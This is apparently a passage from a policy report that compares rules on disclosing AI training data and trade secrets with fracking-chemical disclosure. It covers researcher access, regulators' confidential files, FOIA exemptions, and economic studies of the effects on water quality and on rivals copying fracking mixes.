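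Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires everyone who applies the Act to keep trade secrets confidential. Authorities may request only what they strictly need, must protect it against hackers and must delete it when they no longer need it. The EU's approach therefore exposes fewer secrets than TSCA's, under which EPA keeps large files for years. But if the AI Office never requests a developer's file, no official reads it. California's SB 53 has the same weakness, because the information redacted from safety documents also stays with the developer.

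### Access for outside researchers

The AI Act gives academics no general right to see training data. The EU's Digital Services Act has a procedure that could serve as a model, and researchers have been able to apply for access under it since October 2025. The procedure covers only online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

1. A researcher applies to a national regulator, called a Digital Services Coordinator. She must belong to a research organization, be independent of commercial interests, disclose her funding and show that she can protect the data.
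2. She explains why she needs the data to study a systemic risk in the EU, such as the spread of illegal content, and undertakes to publish her results free of charge.
3. If the regulator approves, it orders the platform to provide access.
4. The platform has 15 days to object. It can argue only that it does not have the data, or that access would seriously endanger security or confidential information, particularly trade secrets.
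5. An objection must propose another way to provide the data, or other data that would serve the same purpose. The regulator then has 15 days to decide.

The last step is the most useful one to copy. Companies could withhold information on a fracking form just by writing "proprietary", but here a platform that claims a trade secret has to offer an alternative, such as totals instead of individual records, or a supervised computer from which the researcher cannot copy files.

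### One corpus, three readers

An invented example shows how these tiers could fit together. A developer trains a text model on 8.6 trillion tokens from four text sources, then refines it with human feedback. A researcher wants to know whether a filter for offensive language also removed harmless text in African American English. The table's middle column combines the file the developer must keep with the developer's answers to one detailed request under Article 91. The last column assumes a rule for AI modelled on the Digital Services Act, but no such rule exists yet.

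| Source | Public page | Regulator's file | Cleared researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, 6 trillion tokens | Its name and a link | The crawls used, the filters, and the size before and after filtering | Amounts of text in each dialect before and after filtering, with a sample of removed pages |
| The developer's crawl of 2 million domains, 2.4 trillion tokens | The crawler's name, the dates and the 200,000 largest domains | All 2 million domains and the amount from each | The same counts and a sample |
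| A licensed news archive, 0.1 trillion tokens | That the developer licensed some text | The publisher's name, the licence and the number of articles | A code instead of the name, and the same counts |
| Scanned second-hand books, 0.1 trillion tokens | That the developer scanned printed books | Titles and purchase records | The same counts, without titles |
| Human feedback, 300,000 rated answers | That contractors rated answers | The full instructions to raters | The instructions on offensive language, on a supervised computer |

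The public page follows the European form, so it gives the total only as a range, from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. A rival that reads it learns the names of a free archive and many large websites. The more valuable facts, such as the filters and the exact mix, appear only in the regulator's file.

In the news archive example, the developer objects that rivals could outbid it if they learned the publisher's name, so it meets its duty to propose an alternative by offering a code instead. The regulator accepts because the researcher doesn't need the name to study dialect. If she were studying whether the archive's politics influenced the model's answers about elections, a code would be useless, and the regulator would probably have to let her see the name under a promise of secrecy.

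A novelist who wants to know whether the developer scanned her book can't find out from the public page, the researcher or the official. The page lists no titles, the researcher never sees them, and the official could look hers up but must keep the file confidential.

### Officials who know but cannot warn

The novelist's problem has a close parallel in fracking. EPA approved dozens of drilling and fracking chemicals after noting health risks, including poisoning of the brain, lungs and liver, while their makers kept the names secret. A lawyer for the campaign group Partnership for Policy Integrity told Marketplace (2017) that EPA's scientists knew the names but could not publish them.

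TSCA lets EPA reveal a confidential chemical name to protect health or the environment. In 2017 more than 100 first responders, health professionals and scientists asked it to reveal the names of 41 chemicals. According to Partnership for Policy Integrity's *First Responders, Health Professionals Question EPA's Decision to Hide Fracking Chemicals* (2019), the agency kept the names secret, and four members of the group wrote again to ask why. EPA may have judged the risks too small to justify disclosure, but outsiders cannot check that judgement without the names. The power to disclose also does little good if EPA can refuse to use it without explaining why.

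State officials have had a similar worry about secrets that EPA shares with them. ECOS (2018), the association of state environmental agencies, asked what a state could tell the public if it based a rule on confidential data, and whether it could at least use a generic name.

The AI Act partly addresses this problem. Article 78 does not prevent authorities from exchanging information or issuing warnings, so the AI Office could alert people to a dangerous model. It is less clear whether a warning could cover one novelist's copyright. Legislators could borrow TSCA's exception for patients, under which a doctor may tell a patient, but not the neighbours, what made him ill. An official could likewise tell the novelist only whether her own book was in the training data. Each answer would cover one title, so a rival could learn little unless it persuaded thousands of authors to ask.

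A congressional committee can also obtain everything the agency holds under EPCRA, a chemical disclosure law, by asking in writing, according to the law's text on govinfo.

### Leaks and theft

Companies have good reason to fear that a regulator will fail to protect their secrets. In 2016 hackers broke into the system through which American companies file reports with the stock-market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, and took results that companies had not yet announced. The Commission later charged several people with trading on 157 of these announcements and making at least $4.1 million. In January 2024 an intruder got into a federal system that held chemical plants' security plans. The agency responsible found no evidence that the intruder had copied anything, but it had to warn the companies.

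Agencies reduce this risk by limiting who can see a secret. EPA gives names withheld under EPCRA to state governors but not to local planners. EPA's *Request for Contractor Access to TSCA Confidential Business Information (CBI)* describes a process that clears each contractor employee individually. In Ohio, such limits kept a list of chemicals from officials who needed it, even though other officials had it.

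An AI regulator can avoid holding most of the data. The invented corpus would take up roughly 35 terabytes as plain text, and an official could search it on the developer's premises, as the opposing side's experts already do in some lawsuits. A leak of the names of unusual sources, the filters and the exact mix is a greater danger, because these might fit on ten pages, which a thief could photograph in a minute and a rival could use the next day. An official should read those pages at the developer's office instead of taking them away.

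### Freedom-of-information requests

Anyone can ask a US agency for its records under the federal Freedom of Information Act, so companies sometimes fear that a rival could obtain their filings. The Act's Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information, and the Supreme Court widened that protection in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019).

The *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each shop received from customers using food stamps. For decades, courts had generally required evidence that publishing commercial information would probably cause substantial competitive harm before they treated it as confidential. The Supreme Court dropped that requirement and held that such information is confidential at least where the owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has promised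 to do the same. Three justices would still have required some genuine harm.

A training-data file that a developer guards closely and gives to a federal agency under a promise of secrecy would easily meet this test. The ruling therefore addresses most of the companies' fear, but the public loses a check on weak claims because the developer would not have to show that a rival could gain anything from the file. *An Environmental FOIA*, a California Law Review article, argues that the exemption already helps keep the public from learning about fracking chemicals. Congress could write a stricter test into a disclosure law, as it did in EPCRA, which still requires a showing that disclosure is likely to cause substantial harm.

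State records laws differ, and a court may define a trade secret more narrowly, as the Wyoming case shows. The European Commission can refuse to release documents if doing so would harm commercial interests, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure.

### Who reads the file

Confidential access also fails if the agency lacks the staff to review what it receives. EPA has struggled for years to review its chemical claims on time. The AI Office had only about 125 staff in 2025 for all its work, which includes promoting the European AI industry as well as supervising developers. A small team can read the documentation for a few dozen large models, but testing whether it is true takes engineers, computing power and repeated visits.

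Outside auditors could do some of this work. On December 3, 2026, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31 (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, so the companies may have to choose auditors before they know exactly what the standards require.

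It is not yet clear whether these audits would cover training data. An audit of internal controls usually checks that a company follows its own procedures. Those might include how staff record where data came from, but an auditor could check this without opening a dataset or comparing it with the public summary. The deadlines also rest on voluntary commitments from September, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026), and the companies would hire the auditors themselves. For the audits to help an author or a researcher, the standards would have to require auditors to sample the data and report to a public body any source that the developer's summary should have mentioned.

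## What disclosure changed and what it cost

Public lists, reviews, audits and confidential files are worthwhile only if people use the information and companies behave differently as a result. Economists have been able to test this for fracking because states adopted their disclosure rules at different times. They have also looked for the harm that companies predicted and found evidence of some.

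### Cleaner water after the fracking rules

The best evidence that disclosure helped comes from *Internalizing Externalities* (Bonetti, Leuz and Michelon, 2025), which uses 325,351 measurements of bromide, chloride, barium and strontium from rivers, lakes and streams in 16 states between 2006 and 2019. Water in deep rock is rich in these four salts, and some of it comes up the well with the used fracking fluid. If an operator spills this wastewater or stores it badly, the salts can reach streams, where monitors can detect them years later.

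The team compared watersheds (areas whose water drains to a common outlet) that already had fracking wells when a state's rule took effect with nearby watersheds that had none. Suppose chloride fell from 20 to 19 milligrams per litre in a fracked watershed after the rule, but rose from 20 to 21 in a neighbouring one because towns put more salt on their roads. Without the rule, the fracked watershed would presumably have reached 21 as well, so the rule's estimated effect is a reduction of about 10%.

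The rules took effect at different times, from August 2010 in Wyoming to March 2015 in Kentucky. A nationwide improvement in equipment would not have matched those dates state by state.

After a disclosure rule took effect, salt concentrations fell by 9% relative to other watersheds in the same sub-basin and by 14% relative to others in the same state. Bromide alone showed no significant change. The team found no similar fall near conventional wells, which the rules did not cover, and no consistent change in unrelated measures such as phosphorus. The result held when they accounted for new state rules on wastewater and well construction.

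Salt levels usually jump between 91 and 180 days after drilling starts, when large amounts of wastewater reach the surface. That jump was 22% smaller after the rules took effect. In the four states with usable records, spills and leaks became 5% to 6% less common. Companies also drilled slightly fewer wells, but more than 90% of the improvement came from cleaner operation.

The benefit to health was probably modest, because fracking had not raised salt levels much. *Large-Sample Evidence on the Impact of Unconventional Oil and Gas Development*, by the same three researchers, had found only very small increases from new wells, with concentrations well below toxic limits. A fall of 9% to 14% looks large beside those increases. The difference may arise because a watershed can contain many wells, but the evidence that salt levels fell is stronger than the evidence for how much they fell.

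### How publication put pressure on operators

FracFocus forms do not list these salts, because they come from the rock and not from the fluid. Readers therefore could not use the forms to track the pollution that decreased. Bonetti and colleagues think the forms worked by showing who was fracking, where and when, and which alarming chemicals they were using. Newspapers, campaigners and neighbours could then put pressure on a particular operator, giving it more reason to avoid a spill.

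Several of their findings support this explanation. After the rules took effect, local newspapers ran more articles about fracking's environmental effects, anti-fracking groups reported more volunteers, and protests became more common. Salt levels fell further in places that had a local newspaper or an environmental group, and in watersheds where listed companies owned more of the wells. They also fell further each time FracFocus made its forms easier to find and use, and in states that gave operators less time to file.

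This evidence is weaker than that on water quality because places with newspapers and active campaigners differ from other places in many ways. Public pressure also grew more in counties with wealthier and better-educated households, so disclosure may have helped people with the least influence less than others.

The team also tested whether trade secret exemptions weakened the rules. They divided the states by how many conditions a company had to meet before it could withhold an ingredient. Salt levels fell somewhat more in the stricter states, but the difference was not statistically significant. With only 16 states, the test could easily have missed a moderate effect. Water quality still improved during years when most forms withheld at least one ingredient, so even a partial list put some pressure on companies.

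Operators also reported a smaller share of hazardous chemicals in their fluids once disclosure became mandatory. That may be a real improvement, but a company can also make its list look safer by marking a hazardous chemical as proprietary.

### What the Toxics Release Inventory can prove

The Toxics Release Inventory, the public database of factories' chemical releases, is older and better known than the fracking rules. Reported releases have fallen a great deal since companies began reporting in 1987, and supporters of disclosure often credit the database for the decline.

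Nobody collected comparable figures on releases before 1987. Researchers therefore studied how share prices reacted to the first reports, or how releases changed afterwards, and Bonetti and colleagues describe the results as mixed. When EPA later added more chemicals to the list, Doshi, Dowell and Toffel used the change to study which kinds of plant responded most to disclosure. Their study covered thousands of plants, but because it compared responses to disclosure, it does not show how much releases would have fallen without it.

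Reported releases can also fall because a plant changes how it calculates them, since the law allows estimates. Switching to a chemical that is not on the list or producing less also lowers the reported figure. *What we Know About What we Know About Toxic Polluter Behavior*, by the economist Linda Bui, lists related problems with the data, including the small number of chemicals covered, the lack of figures on output, and other regulations that affect the same substances. The water study avoids the reporting problem because its measurements came from monitoring stations rather than from the companies.

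In *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions* (2005), Bui tried to separate the effects of disclosure and regulation in oil refining. She linked refineries' reported releases to census data on the same plants and used differences between states. She concluded that people had overestimated the effect of the disclosure database and underestimated the benefits of ordinary limits on other pollutants. Where disclosure did lead refineries to clean up, it was most likely because state and local governments used the figures.

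The way officials present the data may matter too. In *Information Disclosure Policy*, Bae, Wilcoxen and Popp found that when states distributed the figures for their own plants, the total weight of releases fell but the risk to health hardly changed. Plants may have improved their totals by cutting their heaviest releases rather than their most toxic ones.

Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues (2021) found that British listed companies cut their greenhouse gas emissions by about 8%, relative to similar European firms, after a 2013 rule made them publish those emissions. Their gross margins did not change significantly. But the rule was unlikely to expose trade secrets, because a rival can learn very little from a company's total emissions about how it makes its products. A rival can learn more from lists of fracking chemicals, which describe what goes into the process.

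### Did rivals copy the recipes?

*Learning by Viewing?* (Fetter, Steck and colleagues, 2018) tested the companies' main objection using 4,862 Pennsylvania gas wells. From February 2011, operators there had to report their chemicals to the state, but rivals could not easily see these reports. From April 2012, operators had to publish the chemicals they used on FracFocus. The researchers obtained the earlier reports, so they knew what companies had used before the information was easily available to rivals. They also knew when each published form had gone online.

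The similarity score for each pair of wells ranges from 0 (no chemicals in common) to 1 (indistinguishable). The score is *AB* ÷ (*A* + *B* − *AB*), where *A* is the share of one mix made up of chemicals that the other also contains, and *B* is the same share for the other mix. For example, if the shared chemicals make up 90% of one mix and 60% of the other, the score is 0.54 ÷ 0.96, or about 0.56.

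The similarity score for two wells' fracking mixes was about 0.19 lower when the wells had different operators than when they had the same one. The gap narrowed by only about 0.01 when the earlier well's disclosure form was already public, and even that effect is uncertain. According to a 2021 draft of the paper, sharing a fracking contractor raised the score by about 0.10. Among the wells whose contractor the researchers could identify, publication was associated with slightly less similar mixes. Contractors probably spread recipes between operators much more than the public forms did.

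The results for gas output are stronger. Wells produced more gas if their mixes resembled those that productive rivals had already published. For an otherwise average well that the operator Hunt drilled in the northeast of the state, the model predicts six-month output of 403,000 cubic feet of gas per foot of well if the mix was relatively unlike those published mixes, and 520,000, or 29% more, if it was relatively similar. Similarity to productive rivals' unpublished mixes made no detectable difference.

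This is odd, because a mix should work equally well whether or not the engineer copied it from a form. The 2021 draft offers a tentative explanation. The forms also gave each well's location, and copying seemed to help only when both wells were in the same part of the state, where the rock is similar. The valuable information may have been which mix suits which rock, not just the list of ingredients.

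### Fewer experiments

Fetter and colleagues also looked at whether companies tried fewer new mixes. They counted a well as experimental if its mix did not belong to any cluster of similar mixes among the 1,000 most recent wells. The share of experimental wells fell from 6.6% before April 2012 to 3.8% afterwards. The 2021 draft breaks these shares down by operator productivity.

| Operators, by productivity | Experimental wells before | Experimental wells after | Other operators' wells that copied an experiment, before | Copied, after |
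|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 7.4% | 1.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Second quarter | 4.9% | 1.5% | 0.03% | 0.21% |
| Third quarter | 2.0% | 3.0% | 0.18% | 0.56% |
| Highest quarter | 10.3% | 3.5% | 0.06% | 0.64% |

After publication, the best operators experimented much less, and other companies copied their experiments about ten times as often. One would expect both changes if publication made experiments less rewarding.

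But the figures from before disclosure cover only seven months and 38 experimental wells, 11 of them drilled by the best operators. Companies usually experiment less as a technique matures, and the study had no state without a disclosure rule for comparison. It did account for changes in gas prices.

The data also omit ingredients that companies withheld as trade secrets. If operators began withholding their newest ingredients once rivals could read the forms, the disclosed chemicals would look more alike and fewer mixes would look experimental, even if the actual mixes had not changed. The complaint about changed reporting in the Toxics Release Inventory therefore also applies to this evidence of harm.

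### Does secrecy protect real value?

The Pennsylvania results support the companies' claim that some recipes are worth keeping secret. They fit an older survey of American research laboratories, which Fetter and colleagues cite. Managers in the petroleum industry considered secrecy effective for 57% of their new processes, and patents effective for only 37%.

Some fracking companies probably withheld chemicals to hide them from the public rather than to protect valuable recipes. *Comply or Explain* (Jiang, 2024) found that companies that were not innovative withheld more chemicals where nobody was monitoring nearby. A company protecting a recipe from competitors would have little reason to care about monitoring.

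Copying a valuable secret harms the company that had it first, but not necessarily society. If a rival copies a better fracking mix, it gets more gas from its own well, and the first company's well produces as much as before. The first company loses its advantage, for example when both firms bid for the same land. A supplier that sells the mix can lose more, because rivals may start selling the same product.

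Society loses if companies stop looking for better mixes. Each operator may prefer to let competitors pay for failed experiments and then copy what works. Patents address this problem by protecting inventions for a fixed period, and a disclosure rule in effect shortens the protection secrecy would have provided.

As a rough calculation, suppose that publication caused the whole fall in experiments, from 6.6% of wells to 3.8%, and that each experiment was equally useful. There would then be 58% as many discoveries, so companies would have to use each one at about 1.7 times as many wells to make up for the loss. That seems achievable if a good mix spreads from one operator to several. But the loss could be larger if the missing experiments were the best ones, and it could grow over time because discoveries build on each other. Fetter and colleagues did not estimate the net effect.

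### Who would act on training-data summaries?

The AI rules are too new for a study like the one on water quality, which needs years of measurements from before and after a rule. The AI Accountability Lab's grades and Stanford's transparency index measure what developers published, not whether anybody acted on it.

Comparing places will also be harder, because a developer usually releases the same model everywhere. Researchers could instead compare websites just above and just below the cut-off for the European list of the top 10% of scraped domains, to see whether the listed ones blocked more crawlers, signed more licences or filed more lawsuits. This would require developers to start publishing the lists.

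The fracking rules worked largely through neighbours, who had an obvious reason to care about a particular well. For training data, the closest equivalent is copyright owners, who may have more power than neighbours because they can sue for money as well as protest. Their pressure would probably change what developers copy or pay for. It would do much less to reduce a model's biases or protect the private information in its data, because the people affected are scattered and may not know they are.

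Investors could add to the pressure on listed companies such as Meta, as they may have done with listed drillers. They would probably care most about legal risk, so their pressure would also mainly help copyright owners. Customers need simpler disclosures. Fetter and colleagues cite restaurants that improved their hygiene when they had to display a letter grade in the window. A user choosing between chatbots is unlikely to read a long summary, but might notice a clear statement that a company trains on private conversations.

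Regulators may matter more than any of these groups. If Bui is right that the Toxics Release Inventory worked mainly through state and local governments, a training-data summary could be useful even if few members of the public read it. An official could use it to decide which developer to question and what to ask for. But officials can also obtain the details confidentially, so this benefit is a weaker argument for publishing them.

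### Does pressure depend on detail?

In fracking, pressure seems to have depended mostly on a few exact facts, such as the operator's name, the location and the date, and on how quickly and easily people could find them. It did not depend on a complete list of ingredients. By this standard, current AI summaries leave out the wrong information. They give the developer's name and usually some dates, but not the websites, which are the nearest equivalent of a well's location.

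Even with a full list of websites, a novelist could not tell whether her own book was in the data. The fracking evidence is therefore encouraging for campaigns about a developer's general conduct, but it offers little guidance on individual claims.

Pressure also works only if people can check the outcome. Water monitoring could show whether streams became cleaner, regardless of what operators reported. Outsiders have no comparable way to confirm that a developer has stopped using a source, so a developer under pressure could improve its summary without improving its training data.

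### What could rivals gain?

Operators in Pennsylvania could see the ingredients and concentrations of a rival's mix, the well's location and how much gas it produced, which let them work out which recipes succeeded. AI developers can already see how well a rival's model performs on public tests. If they could also see the exact mixture of its training data, they would be in much the same position, so the Pennsylvania study is a reasonable warning against publishing exact mixtures. It is much weaker evidence against the summaries that California and the European Union require, because they omit the mixture.

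Imitation would also be slower in AI than in fracking. A fracking operator can buy the same chemicals as a rival and use them on its next well, whereas an AI developer would have to collect similar data, perhaps negotiate licences, and pay for another training run. Vendors that sell data to several developers may already spread know-how among them, as fracking contractors seem to have done among operators. But AI developers compete for the same customers more directly than gas producers do, so a company whose methods were copied could lose sales as well as its lead.
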